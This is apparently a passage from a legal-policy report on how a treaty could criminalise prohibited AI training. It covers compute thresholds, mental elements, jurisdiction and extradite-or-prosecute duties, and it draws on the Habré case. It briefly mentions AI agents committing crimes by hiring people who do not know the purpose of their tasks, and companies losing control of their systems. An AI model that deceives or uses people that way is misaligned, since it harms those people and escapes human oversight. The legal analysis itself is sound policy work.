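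Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an American counterpart. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, provides for up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It also covers attempts. They had not released the full text when they announced the bill in early September, and it was unclear how much support the bill would get (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)).

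### A number, a capability or a list of acts

These bills and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues define the prohibited activity differently, which affects what a prosecutor has to prove.

The simplest definition is a compute threshold, which might make it an offence to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP without authorisation. The prosecutor does not have to show that the model was dangerous, and developers can work out in advance whether their plan is legal. The drawback is that someone who trains a harmless model at twice the limit also commits the crime. Scher and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the treaty's technical body exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

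The draft's definitions would need to be more precise for a criminal court. The draft limits a training run to 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) to 10^23 FLOP. Both limits apply to each run. It is not clear whether a developer would break the second limit by performing ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on one model, since each run is under the limit but the total is 9 × 10^23. Diplomats can resolve that ambiguity by consultation, but a defendant would be entitled to the benefit of the doubt.

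Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict training by what the resulting system can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. This unpredictability is an even bigger problem for criminal law, since developers could not know whether they were committing the offence until they had finished training. The British definition is also hard to apply because nobody can safely test whether an AI system could defeat the army. The American summary includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor could plausibly argue that models already on sale do so.

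A capability test works better for deployment, because by then there is a finished model to examine. It would also catch a dangerous model that a skilled team had trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which the compute threshold would miss.

The third option is to list the prohibited acts. The British draft, for example, bans automating AI research. The ban applies when an AI system materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each stage. This could cover a small team with few chips. It also looks easy to evade, since a company could have an employee approve each stage without reading much of it.

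It's probably best to define different offences in different ways. A fixed numerical threshold suits training, a capability test suits deployment, and a short list can cover related acts, such as keeping or transferring an illegal model.

### When the limit can change overnight

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the director of the technical body can change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it. This power makes sense for a regulator, because better training methods could make 10^24 FLOP dangerous very quickly, but it is awkward when the limit is part of the definition of a crime.

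Suppose inspectors have approved a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the engineers have completed 6 × 10^23 when the director lowers the limit to 5 × 10^23. A court cannot punish them for the calculations they have done. It could punish them for continuing, but only if the new limit had become law in their country and they could have known about it. In countries where only the legislature can create crimes, it might not vote within the thirty days. In the meantime, the same run could be a crime in one state party and legal in another, and the dual criminality requirement would block extradition between them.

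Drug law offers a partial precedent. UN conventions allow an international commission to add substances to the lists that parties must control, though under the 1971 convention on psychotropic drugs a decision normally takes full effect only after 180 days. The US Attorney General can act faster, temporarily banning a new drug on 30 days' notice, with prison for those who make it. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). But the Attorney General answers to American institutions, and a foreign director who could change American criminal law without notice would face much stronger objections.

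A drafter can avoid most of this by keeping the criminal limit separate from emergency limits. The treaty would set the criminal limit at 10^24 FLOP and allow changes only with notice and time for parties to legislate. If the director urgently imposed a lower limit, national authorities would order the affected developers to stop, and knowingly continuing after receiving the order would be an offence. Similarly, under the British draft, ministers can issue suspension notices and emergency directions, and ignoring one carries up to two years in prison, which is enough for a one-year dual criminality rule. The treaty should also settle whether someone who broke a temporary limit remains punishable after it lapses, because many legal systems give defendants the benefit of a later, milder law.

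### What the accused must have known

Developers often estimate FLOP from the number of chips, the running time and how efficiently the chips worked, so the figure may not be exact. Scher and colleagues give the top speed of an H100 chip as 989 trillion operations per second. A thousand of these chips running for 25 days would perform about 8.5 × 10^23 operations at 40% of that speed, and about 1.07 × 10^24 at 50%. An engineer who expected 40% and got 50% would exceed a limit of 10^24 without meaning to.

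Whether that engineer is guilty depends on the mental element of the offence. If the prosecutor must prove knowledge, the engineer is not guilty. If recklessness is enough, the engineer is guilty only if they saw a serious risk of going over the limit and carried on. Under strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, the engineer is guilty.

An offence of intending to build superintelligence would be much harder to prove, because most defendants would say they wanted something else. To deal with this, Scher and colleagues' draft provides that unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". States can agree to treat each other that way, but in a criminal trial the presumption would relieve the prosecution of proving the most serious part of its case. The European Court of Human Rights tolerates presumptions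 only within reasonable limits that respect the rights of the defence, and many judges would be reluctant to accept one this important. It is simpler to leave the aim out of the offence and punish knowingly exceeding the limit.

The British draft defines recklessness very broadly. It covers developers who failed to give a substantial risk "due consideration" when a reasonable person with their expertise would have. Under English criminal law, people are usually reckless only if they were aware of the risk, so the draft's standard is closer to negligence, and the offence carries a possible life sentence. The draft also presumes a substantial risk whenever the work materially improved one of the listed dangerous skills. A country with a narrower offence might refuse extradition in the weaker cases.

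For an offence meant to support extradition, requiring knowledge or a conventional form of recklessness is safer than imposing strict liability, although there is a respectable argument for the latter. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers crimes that AI agents might commit by hiring people who do not know the purpose of their tasks. Nobody involved may have a guilty mind, and Krook would hold developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. A large laboratory could present a similar problem if one team books the chips, another writes the code and nobody adds up the total computation. That is a good reason to fine the company, but a weak reason to imprison the engineer who started the last job.

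### Attempts, helpers and companies

A threshold offence is complete only when the training compute passes the threshold. If police stop a planned run of 10^25 FLOP after 3 × 10^23, nobody has yet trained an illegal model. The treaty therefore needs to cover attempts, and probably agreements to commit the offence. It cannot leave these to national law, because countries' laws on them differ too much. The Philippines had no general conspiracy offence when it negotiated its extradition treaty with the United States, so the negotiators wrote an express exception to dual criminality for conspiracies.

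Financing should be a separate offence, because an investor in a state that has joined the treaty may be the only person within reach of prosecution when the laboratory and its staff are in one that has not. The 1999 convention on terrorist financing treats providing the money as a crime even if nobody uses it for an attack. An AI treaty could do the same for anyone who funds a training run, or supplies chips, cloud services or expertise for one, knowing that it will exceed the limit.

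Knowledge is important here because many people contribute innocently to a data centre. The British draft treats anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to an offence as having committed it. To use the defence, they must show that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known they were contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An electrician would easily pass the first two tests but might struggle with the third. Rules this broad would give foreign courts a reason to hesitate.

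The separate rule for companies has to allow for legal systems that do not recognise corporate crimes. The 1997 convention on bribing foreign officials requires parties to hold companies liable, but accepts non-criminal penalties such as fines where a country's law allows nothing else. An AI treaty could copy that rule, but would also need to make clear that a penalty for the company does not protect the executives who gave the orders.

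### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows how a ban on states can be extended to individuals through criminal law. Article VII requires each party to prohibit everyone on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and to enact criminal penalties. Each party must also apply those penalties to its own citizens wherever they act. An AI treaty could copy these provisions almost word for word. They would improve on the British bill by covering the engineer who left for Singapore, if the engineer is British. But Article VII does not require a party to do anything about a foreigner who makes a chemical weapon abroad and then settles on its territory.

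The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic project on chemical and biological weapons, drafted a convention to close that gap. The draft contains an extradite-or-prosecute clause, backed by jurisdiction over suspects present in a state's territory. Its list of offences is the best starting point for an AI treaty. The list covers anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires, stockpiles, retains, transfers or uses a biological or chemical weapon, or who builds a facility to produce them. It also covers ordering, assisting, encouraging or attempting these acts, and threatening to use the weapons.

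Much of the Harvard Sussex draft's definition of the crime carries over directly to AI. Producing weapons becomes training a model above the limit, retaining them becomes keeping the weights, and transferring them covers a researcher who carries a copy abroad. The draft also allows a defence for people who reasonably believed that the treaty did not prohibit their conduct, which would suit a technical offence with a limit that changes.

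The definition of a weapon does not carry over to AI as well. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. AI developers nearly always have a peaceful purpose. ControlAI and MIRI fear that a well-meaning company will lose control of its system, so the British draft rules out the defence that the work was intended to produce benefits. An AI offence has to be defined by the act itself, which makes the exact wording of the limit more important.

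Governments have never adopted the Harvard Sussex draft, although it builds on two widely accepted treaties that already ban the weapons it covers. For an AI convention, governments would have to agree on the ban and the crime together.

### Crimes against humanity and omnicide

Some people would prefer to describe prohibited AI development in the language of atrocity crimes. One legal advantage is that Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows trials for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law recognised by the community of nations, even if no national statute covered them. States are also negotiating a convention on crimes against humanity at the UN. The International Law Commission's draft includes an extradite-or-prosecute article, and the General Assembly has scheduled a treaty conference for 2028 and 2029.

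A crime against humanity is an act such as murder or enslavement that someone knowingly commits as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. A government that used AI to organise a massacre could meet that definition, but a company that trains an oversized model would not, because it is not attacking anyone. Negotiators could include such training only by dropping the requirement of an attack, which would endanger a proposed convention on crimes against humanity that its supporters have awaited for decades.

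Some people propose a new crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. They argue that it differs from both genocide and crimes against humanity and needs its own convention, because new technologies could put human extinction within reach of small groups. The charge would be useful against the few people who might want to destroy humanity, although prosecutors could only charge attempts and preparations. But AI developers do not want human extinction, so a charge that required intent would miss almost everyone the treaty is aimed at.

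A version of the offence based on recklessness, which punished people for knowingly taking a high risk of extinction, would come closer. The court would then have to decide how high the risk was. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. The defence could call experts from the majority who gave a lower figure.

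## Giving courts jurisdiction over a suspect who has moved

Even if State D has made prohibited AI training a crime, its courts may be unable to try the founder. Criminal courts normally hear cases about acts committed in their own country, and the founder only changed planes in D. D can prosecute instead of extraditing only if its law gives its courts jurisdiction (the power to hear a case) over acts committed abroad. The International Law Commission called establishing this jurisdiction "a logical prior step" to carrying out the obligation.

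Senegal joined the torture convention in 1986 without giving its courts jurisdiction over torture committed abroad by foreigners against foreigners. In 2000, a Senegalese judge indicted Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad, who had lived in Senegal since 1990. An appeal court threw out the case because Senegalese courts had no jurisdiction over such crimes, and the country's highest court agreed in 2001. Parliament did not change the law until 2007. The International Court of Justice later found that this delay had affected Senegal's ability to carry out its other duties under the convention. An AI treaty should therefore set a deadline for parties to pass their jurisdiction laws, ideally before the treaty takes effect for them.

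### The grounds of jurisdiction

Treaties give courts jurisdiction by listing links between a state and a crime, which lawyers call grounds.

**Territory** is the most familiar ground for jurisdiction. The UN's Convention against Torture (1984) requires each party to cover offences committed "in any territory under its jurisdiction" or on ships and aircraft registered in that state.

**The suspect's nationality** allows a state to try its own citizens for what they do abroad. The torture convention requires this without conditions. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, a 2001 treaty usually known as the Budapest Convention, requires it only if the act was also a crime where it took place, or if it took place outside every state's territory. That condition would seriously weaken an AI treaty, because it would exclude an engineer who moved to a non-party where the training was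 legal. A drafter should copy the torture convention instead. Covering people who were residents of a party when they acted would also help, since some engineers will be living in countries where they aren't citizens.

**Jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality** allows a state to try people who harm its citizens abroad. The torture convention requires a state to establish this jurisdiction only "if that State considers it appropriate". This jurisdiction helps little against illegal training, which has no identifiable victim unless the model later harms someone.

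A state can claim jurisdiction based on **effects** when conduct abroad causes harm inside its borders. None of the four treaties compared below names effects as a basis, but two come close. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the Budapest Convention treats an attack on a computer as taking place where the computer is, even if the attacker is elsewhere. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, in the text published by the Council of the EU, lets a party claim jurisdiction over offences "against the State Party". An effects rule would suit deployment, for example if someone in State C released a model that then broke into hospital computers in State D. It is too broad for training, because if a risk of harm were enough, every state could claim jurisdiction over every large training run.

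**Presence** means that the suspect is in the country, whatever the nationality of those involved and wherever the act took place.

| Ground | Hijacking (1970) | Torture (1984) | Budapest (2001) | UN cybercrime (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Required for the states where the aircraft is registered or lands with the suspect aboard | Required | Required | Required |
| Suspect's nationality | Not listed | Required | Required with conditions; states can opt out | Optional |
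| Victim's nationality | Not listed | Optional | Not listed | Optional |
| Effects | Not listed | Not listed | Partly covered by territory | Optional for offences against the state |
| Presence | Required if the state does not extradite to a state with a listed link | Required on the same terms | Required only after refusing extradition because the suspect is a citizen | Required in that case, otherwise optional |

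All four treaties preserve any wider jurisdiction that a state has under its own law, so a treaty does not forbid a ground of jurisdiction by leaving it out. The UN cybercrime convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 parties, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), and in mid-2026 the UN Treaty Collection listed 79 signatories but only three parties.

### Four wordings of the presence rule

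The *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* requires each party to have presence-based jurisdiction whatever the suspect's citizenship, and even if no other state has requested extradition. The torture convention uses almost the same words. In a memo on that convention, the US State Department (2014) said it was uncontested that parties must establish "universal jurisdiction when an offender is present".

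The torture convention also protects defendants in these cases by requiring the evidence for prosecution and conviction to be at least as strong as in cases based on territory or nationality. An AI treaty should keep that rule, because the state that catches a suspect may have little evidence of its own.

The Budapest Convention is much narrower. It requires presence-based jurisdiction only when a party has refused another party's extradition request solely because the suspect is its own citizen. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, this rule is meant to ensure that countries that refuse to extradite their citizens can try them at home. Parties cannot opt out of it, although they can opt out of jurisdiction over their citizens' crimes abroad. The UN cybercrime convention also makes presence-based jurisdiction mandatory when a party refuses extradition solely because of nationality.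 For other suspects, a party "may" establish it.

Assuming the founder is not a citizen of State D, these differences determine what D can do. The hijacking wording requires D to give its courts the power to try the founder. The Budapest wording does not, so if State A never requests extradition, perhaps because its government quietly wants the company to succeed, the founder can leave. The UN wording lets D's parliament decide whether to give its courts that power, so a well-advised founder could plan a route through countries that have not done so.

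The two cybercrime treaties are poor models for this article, although they are the closest to AI in subject. The Budapest Convention covers offences of very different gravity, and its drafters limited extradition to those punishable by at least a year in prison because some parties might punish illegal access to a computer quite lightly. They had less reason to insist that every country be able to try every foreign hacker who passed through. The case for such a requirement is much stronger in a treaty that treats illegal AI training as a danger to everyone.

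The hijacking wording has a political drawback. Suppose a researcher has always lived in State C, trains a large model there legally, and is arrested while on holiday in State D. C would probably object that other countries were holding its citizens to a treaty it had rejected. Several governments might defend an AI developer this way, though few would defend a hijacker.

A compromise would limit presence-based jurisdiction to people who had been citizens or residents of a party, or had worked for a company based in one, at any time since the treaty was signed. This would still cover people who moved to escape the ban, but not developers who had spent their whole careers in C, and they could become the larger problem if C built up its own industry. The compromise is probably worth offering only if important states would otherwise refuse to join.

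### Where an AI offence takes place

Even the territorial ground is hard to apply when people in one country train a model on machines in another. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues addresses this through its ban on assisting prohibited research, which makes each state responsible for the part of the conduct that happens within its borders. In their example, a firm based in one country employs someone living in a second, who runs chips in a third. The firm's state deals with the funding and supervision, the employee's state with the work, and the third state with the hosting.

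This is a good approach for criminal law as well. If each part is an offence in its own right, no court has to decide which state the training happened in. The approach also works when one of the states is a non-party. If the chips are in a country that allows the training, the other two states can still prosecute what happened on their own territory.

But the illustration belongs to the draft's article on research. The article on training runs bars each party from permitting illegal runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". It does not specify whether that includes a company that is registered in the country but has all its staff and chips elsewhere, and a criminal court would need a clearer rule.

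The hijacking convention's rule for leased aircraft is a close model for rented chips. When an airline leases an aircraft without a crew, the country of registration may have little to do with the flight, so the convention also requires jurisdiction in the state where the lessee has its principal place of business. Renting a cluster of chips and operating it remotely is much like leasing such an aircraft, and an AI treaty could likewise give jurisdiction to the state where the customer has its principal place of business, even if the customer has never sent anyone to the data centre.

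A developer could also spread one training run over several countries. Three data centres in different countries that each performed 4 × 10^23 operations would together perform 1.2 × 10^24, which is over the draft's limit of 10^24. A court that could consider only the computation in its own country would find that the developer had stayed under the limit. The jurisdiction article should say that a state's courts have jurisdiction if any part of the run took place on its territory, and that they must count the whole run.

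The link to a country still has to meet some minimum, because developers' commands and code pass through many countries, often without their knowledge. The drafters of the Budapest Convention considered requiring jurisdiction for the state where a satellite was registered. They decided against it, partly because a satellite is often "a mere conduit" for a transmission and the signal would begin or end somewhere on Earth anyway. An AI treaty could likewise exclude countries that only relay data or hold an automatic backup of the code, but cover those where someone knowingly stores the finished weights.

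That reasoning would work less well for chips in orbit, because the computation would take place off the Earth. The place from which the engineers sent commands would still provide a territorial link.

### The four-state example

Suppose the founder in the example is a citizen of State A and managed the project from there, and the engineers are citizens of State B. The treaty uses the torture convention's rule on nationality and the hijacking convention's rule on presence. The table shows which states could try each suspect on these grounds.

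| Ground | Founder | Engineers | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | A, for directing the run | B, for operating the chips | A; also B, if its law attributes the engineers' work to the company |
| Suspect's nationality | A | B | A, if registration counts as nationality |
| Victim's nationality | No state | No state | No state |
| Effects | No state until the model causes harm | No state until the model causes harm | No state until the model causes harm |
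| Presence | D | B, or any party they visit | No state |

The chips are in State C, which perhaps gives it the strongest territorial link. But State C does not appear because it has not made the training a crime, so its prosecutors cannot charge anyone for it.

In this version, presence-based jurisdiction is mainly a backup, since A has two good grounds for trying the founder and D can extradite. It becomes essential if the founder is a citizen of C and managed everything from there. A's only link is then the company's registration or place of business, which the treaty may not recognise as a ground for trying an individual. If it does not, D may be the only party with a clear right to try the founder, even though D has no connection with the project.

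Making a ground mandatory can also make extradition easier. Some countries extradite only for crimes that took place in the requesting state. To satisfy them, the hijacking and torture conventions treat the offence as if it had also taken place in every state that *must* establish jurisdiction because of a listed link. If the founder had directed the training while travelling and had never worked in A, this rule would still help A obtain extradition, provided nationality was a mandatory ground. The Budapest Convention's article on extradition has no equivalent rule.

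### When several states want the same suspect

The more grounds for jurisdiction a treaty lists, the more likely two states are to claim the same suspect. State A may want to try the founder at home, while State B wants to try the founder alongside the engineers.

The Budapest Convention requires states with competing claims to consult "where appropriate" about the best place for a trial. Under its commentary, they may hold a single trial or try different participants separately, and a state may decline consultation that might harm its investigation. The UN cybercrime convention contains a similar duty, but it applies to states exercising jurisdiction on territorial grounds or on the optional grounds of nationality and harm to the state. As worded, the duty does not cover a state relying only on the suspect's presence. An AI treaty should extend it to that state, because that state has the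 suspect in custody.

Neither treaty ranks the states' claims to jurisdiction. In AI cases, the state where the suspect worked should probably come first, since most of the witnesses and documents will be there, and a state whose only basis for jurisdiction is the suspect's presence should come last. That would send the founder to A and leave the engineers in B. Separate trials are a little risky, because two courts could reach different conclusions about how much computation the same run used.

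States can settle some claims to jurisdiction in advance. When several countries jointly operate an airline with internationally registered aircraft, the hijacking convention requires them to designate one of them as the state of registration for each aircraft. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties would have to update a register of their large chip clusters at least every 90 days. For a data centre that several countries run together, the register could list the state with the first claim to prosecute, though this would not help with a secret data centre.

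### Double jeopardy

A person tried in one country may still face trial for the same act in another. Omar Rezaq hijacked an Egyptian airliner to Malta in 1985. He pleaded guilty there and served about seven years of a 25-year sentence. American agents took custody of him in Nigeria in 1993, and a US court sentenced him to life in prison. In *United States v. Rezaq* (1998), an appeals court rejected his argument that the hijacking convention prevented a second prosecution.

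The convention has no rule against double jeopardy (trying someone twice for the same offence). The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does, but the UN committee that monitors it interprets the rule as applying only within a single state. Countries in Europe's Schengen area, however, generally recognise each other's final judgments.

An AI treaty with five grounds of jurisdiction needs its own rule against repeated trials, or an engineer could be tried in one country after another. The obvious rule is that a final conviction or acquittal in one party prevents a trial for the same conduct in the others. However, a friendly government could then protect a founder by arranging a weak prosecution and a small fine. The statute of the International Criminal Court allows a second trial if the purpose of the first was to shield the suspect, and an AI treaty could borrow that exception.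 The treaty should also state that a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges does not count as an acquittal, because otherwise one unwilling party could prevent a trial in all the others.

The protection should cover only past conduct. If a court acquits the founder of training the model and the founder then knowingly keeps the illegal weights, that is a new offence.

### Companies

A company cannot be detained, so states need a link other than presence to establish jurisdiction over it. The place of registration is the simplest link, but also the easiest to change. The principal place of business, which the hijacking convention uses, is harder to change because moving it usually means moving managers and operations. A treaty could use both links as they stood at the time of the offence, so that a company could not escape jurisdiction by re-registering after an investigation began.

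The 1999 convention on terrorist financing has useful wording on company liability. Each party must be able to hold a company liable if the company is located on the party's territory or organised under its laws, and a person responsible for managing or controlling the company committed the offence in that role. In the example, this would apply to State A and, if the company had an office there, to State B. Under the UN cybercrime convention, a company's liability can be criminal, civil or administrative and is additional to that of the people who committed the offence, but the penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

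Jurisdiction over a company achieves little if the state cannot seize any of the company's assets. Courts generally do not collect another country's criminal fines unless a treaty or special law requires it. If the company moved its money to State C before the trial, A could impose a large fine and collect almost none of it. The treaty should therefore require parties to enforce each other's fines and confiscation orders against any bank accounts, shares or chips on their territory. A company with assets only in C would still be out of reach, so the parties would have to pursue its managers and investors when they travelled.

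## What the state holding the suspect must do

Suppose State D has made prohibited AI training a crime and given its courts jurisdiction over anyone present in the country. The founder is at the passport desk, and the next flight leaves in two hours. Under the hijacking and torture conventions, D now has several duties, the first of which apply before it decides whether to extradite or prosecute.

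### Custody, inquiry and notification

If the circumstances warrant it, D must first keep the founder in the country. Confiscating the founder's passport or ordering house arrest may be enough. Under the torture convention, these measures can last only as long as D needs to start criminal or extradition proceedings, and D must help a foreign suspect contact a representative of their own country. D has some discretion in judging the circumstances, which a reluctant government could use to let the founder leave.

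D must also make an immediate preliminary inquiry into the facts. The fullest judicial account of this duty is the International Court of Justice's 2012 judgment on Senegal's treatment of Hissène Habré, *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite (Belgium v. Senegal)*. The inquiry is supposed to establish whether the evidence supports the suspicion. Investigators have to open a case file and collect documents and witness statements. They should also seek help from the country where the crime took place and any other country where complaints have been filed. A Senegalese judge had confirmed Habré's identity and informed him of the accusations, but the Court held that this was not an inquiry because nobody had looked into the charges.

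The duty to inquire begins as soon as the authorities have reason to suspect someone on their territory. In Habré's case, the Court held that the authorities had such reason, at the latest, when victims filed the first complaint. Illegal AI training will rarely have victims who can file a complaint, so suspicion is more likely to come from another country's arrest notice or an alert from the treaty's inspectors. An AI treaty should specify that either is enough to start the duty. Otherwise, D could claim that it had no reason to suspect the founder.

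Finally, D must tell the states with a territorial or nationality link to the case that it is holding the founder, and why. After its inquiry, it must report the findings to them and say whether it intends to prosecute. They can then decide whether to request extradition.

### Extraditing the suspect or submitting the case

If D chooses extradition, it can send the founder only to a state that has jurisdiction over the offence. It must also use the formal extradition procedure. The International Law Commission warned that a state cannot meet its duty by deporting suspects or handing them over informally, because they would lose the legal protections of extradition. The Commission also concluded that a state must not apply its conditions for extradition in bad faith to shield a suspect, as Barrie (2016) highlights in *A Synopsis of the International Law Commission's Final Report*.

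If D does not extradite the founder, it must submit the case to its prosecutors, who may decide against charges, as they could with any other serious crime. In the 1990s, for example, a Dutch prosecutor declined to charge Augusto Pinochet while Pinochet was visiting Amsterdam. A court accepted the decision, partly because the evidence was in Chile and the Netherlands had no arrangement for obtaining it.

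An AI case could easily end the same way. If the records of the training run are on servers in State C and C will not share them, D's prosecutor may be unable to prove that the run exceeded the limit and may properly drop the case. But a government that wanted to protect the founder could tell its prosecutor to give the same explanation. Other states would struggle to distinguish the two situations unless they could see the prosecutor's reasoning.

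### When the duty to prosecute begins

The International Law Commission divided extradite-or-prosecute clauses into two main types. In the first, the duty to prosecute begins only when a state has received an extradition request and refused it. The counterfeiting convention of 1929 and most general extradition treaties work this way. In the second, the duty begins when the suspect is present in the state's territory, although the state can end the duty by granting an extradition request.

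The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect victims of war, contain the clearest examples of a duty based on the suspect's presence. Each party must search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and bring them before its own courts, whatever their nationality. It may instead hand them over to another party that has shown there is a case to answer.

Lawyers usually put the Hague formula in the same group, but its wording is less clear. It requires a state to submit the case "if it does not extradite" the suspect, which could mean either that the state has refused a request or that the suspect is still in its territory. The Commission acknowledged that the text leaves this unresolved. The UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the torture convention, and the International Court of Justice have both read that convention's very similar clause as requiring a state to submit the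 case even if no state has requested extradition. A drafter can remove the doubt by adding "whether or not any state requests extradition".

There is a reasonable case for waiting for a request. The state where the crime took place is usually best placed to gather the evidence, as Barrie noted, and a request shows that it is willing to help. If no request were required, a small country with a busy airport might have to investigate a traveller's work on another continent without another state's help.

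If a state must prosecute only after refusing an extradition request, the suspect is safe as long as no government makes one. Habré lived openly in Senegal from 1990, and Belgium made its first extradition request in 2005. Under such a clause, Senegal would have had no duty to prosecute him during those 15 years. An AI developer whose home government quietly supported the work would be just as safe. An AI treaty should therefore apply the duty whenever a suspect is present in a state's territory, and help small states with the cost.

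### Hissène Habré in Senegal

Habré took power in Chad in 1982 and ruled until his former adviser Idriss Déby overthrew him on 1 December 1990. *Chad* (Human Rights Watch and International Commission of Jurists, 2026) describes widespread political killings, systematic torture and thousands of arbitrary arrests under Habré's government. After a brief stay in Cameroon, he received political asylum in Senegal and settled in Dakar.

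In January 2000, seven Chadians and a victims' association filed a complaint in Senegal against Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad. A judge indicted him nine days later and placed him under house arrest, but higher courts then stopped the case for lack of jurisdiction. Meanwhile, 21 people filed complaints in Belgium between November 2000 and December 2001. A Belgian investigating judge travelled to Chad in 2002 to collect evidence, with the Chadian government's cooperation.

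Belgium issued an arrest warrant and requested Habré's extradition in September 2005. Two months later, the Dakar appeal court held that he had immunity as a former head of state and that it could not rule on the request. The same court had stopped his prosecution in 2000, so Senegal's judges had now blocked both ways of meeting its obligation to extradite or prosecute. The day after the 2005 ruling, the government referred the matter to the African Union, which told Senegal in July 2006 to try Habré "on behalf of Africa".

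The Committee against Torture had already found Senegal in breach of the convention that May, and had given it 90 days to report what it was doing in response. Senegal changed its criminal law in 2007 and its constitution in 2008 to make a trial possible, but then said it could not afford one. Donors did not agree on a budget of €8.6 million until November 2010. That same month, a West African regional court ruled that Senegal had to respect the ban on retroactive punishment and could try Habré only before a special international court.

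Belgium sent three more extradition requests in 2011 and 2012. The Dakar court rejected two of them over paperwork, in one case partly because the copy of the arrest warrant was not authentic. It had not ruled on the last one when the International Court of Justice gave judgment.

Belgium had sued Senegal in that court in February 2009. Belgium asked the judges to order Senegal to keep Habré under surveillance until they ruled, but they saw no need after Senegal promised not to let him leave. On 20 July 2012 the Court ruled against Senegal. A month later, Senegal and the African Union agreed to set up the Extraordinary African Chambers, a special court within the Senegalese judicial system. Each of its trial and appeal panels had two Senegalese judges and a presiding judge from another country.

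Habré's trial began in July 2015, as Fox News' *Senegal court upholds life sentence for Chad ex leader Habre* reported. On 30 May 2016 the judges convicted him of crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture and sentenced him to life in prison. Habré refused to recognise the court. In April 2017 the appeal judges upheld the life sentence but acquitted him of rape, according to *Court upholds life sentence for Chad's Habre on appeal*. He died in August 2021 after eight years in custody. The appeal judges also awarded about €123 million to nearly 7,400 victims and survivors. Chad's government paid roughly €15 million in 2024, but the African Union's fund for the rest has not begun work.

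The case shows that an extradite-or-prosecute clause can eventually bring a well-protected suspect to trial, though it is harder to judge how much the clause contributed. Senegal acted within weeks of the judgment after twelve years of delay, which suggests the ruling mattered. But Senegal had also elected a new president, Macky Sall, in March 2012, and his government was more willing to hold a trial. The victims' long campaign had kept the case going, and Belgium became involved because some of them had moved there and become citizens. An AI case would probably have no such victims. The state most likely to take Belgium's role might be one that had given up its own AI projects under the treaty and did not want others to gain from cheating.

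### What the International Court of Justice decided

The International Court of Justice held that the torture convention makes prosecution an obligation and extradition an option that releases the state from it. The Court therefore did not order Senegal to send Habré to Belgium. It unanimously ordered Senegal to submit the case to its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite him. In the AI example, State A could not use this kind of clause to insist on getting the founder back, but it could insist that D submit the case to its prosecutors.

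The Court rejected every reason that Senegal or its courts had given for the delay. Lack of money, the referral to the African Union and the regional court's ruling did not justify it. Senegal also could not rely on its own courts' decisions or on its failure to pass the necessary law until 2007, because a state may not use domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty. Parties to an AI treaty would likewise be responsible if they failed to legislate, although their prosecutors would be unable to act until the necessary laws were passed.

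The judgment also limited the duty to torture committed after the convention took effect for Senegal in June 1987, although Senegal was free to prosecute Habré for earlier acts. Belgium, which joined in 1999, could demand compliance from then on. Likewise, unless an AI treaty said otherwise, a state that joined it in 2030 would have no duty to prosecute someone for a training run completed in 2029. The state might have to act, however, if that person still held the weights.

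Senegal argued that Belgium had no right to sue because none of the victims had been Belgian when the crimes took place. The judges rejected this argument by fourteen votes to two. They reasoned that all parties to the convention share an interest in preventing torture and punishing those responsible, so each party owes its duties to all the others. They added that if a state needed a special interest to sue, in many cases no state could. Human Rights Watch and the International Commission of Jurists credit this reasoning with opening the way for later cases, including Canada and the Netherlands against Syria over torture and The Gambia against Myanmar over genocide.

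This part of the judgment is especially valuable for AI because the danger from an illegal training run is shared, and it may not have harmed any state in particular. The International Law Commission thought other treaties could create duties of this kind even if they do not concern the most fundamental rules of international law. But the Court based its reasoning on the purpose of the torture convention and the values behind it, and judges might hesitate to treat a compute threshold the same way. It would be safer for an AI treaty to expressly give every party the right to sue.

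That right is useful only if a court can hear the dispute. The torture convention requires states to try negotiation and then arbitration. If they cannot agree on how to organise the arbitration within six months, either side can go to the International Court of Justice. However, states can opt out of this procedure when they join, as the United States and China did. The treaty drafted by Miotti provides only for negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose, so a state sheltering a developer could refuse to go to court.

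### Surrender to an international or hybrid court

Instead of extraditing or prosecuting a suspect, a state may sometimes be able to surrender them to an international criminal court, which the International Law Commission called the "third alternative". The 2006 convention on enforced disappearance expressly allows this if the state has recognised that court's jurisdiction, and the Commission reported a suggestion that new treaties do the same.

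The court can also be a hybrid of national and international elements. The Commission gave the Extraordinary African Chambers and the courts for Cambodia, Sierra Leone and Lebanon as examples. Xue Hanqin, one of the two judges who thought Belgium had no right to sue, wrote that Senegal could have met its obligation by surrendering Habré to a tribunal created by the African Union.

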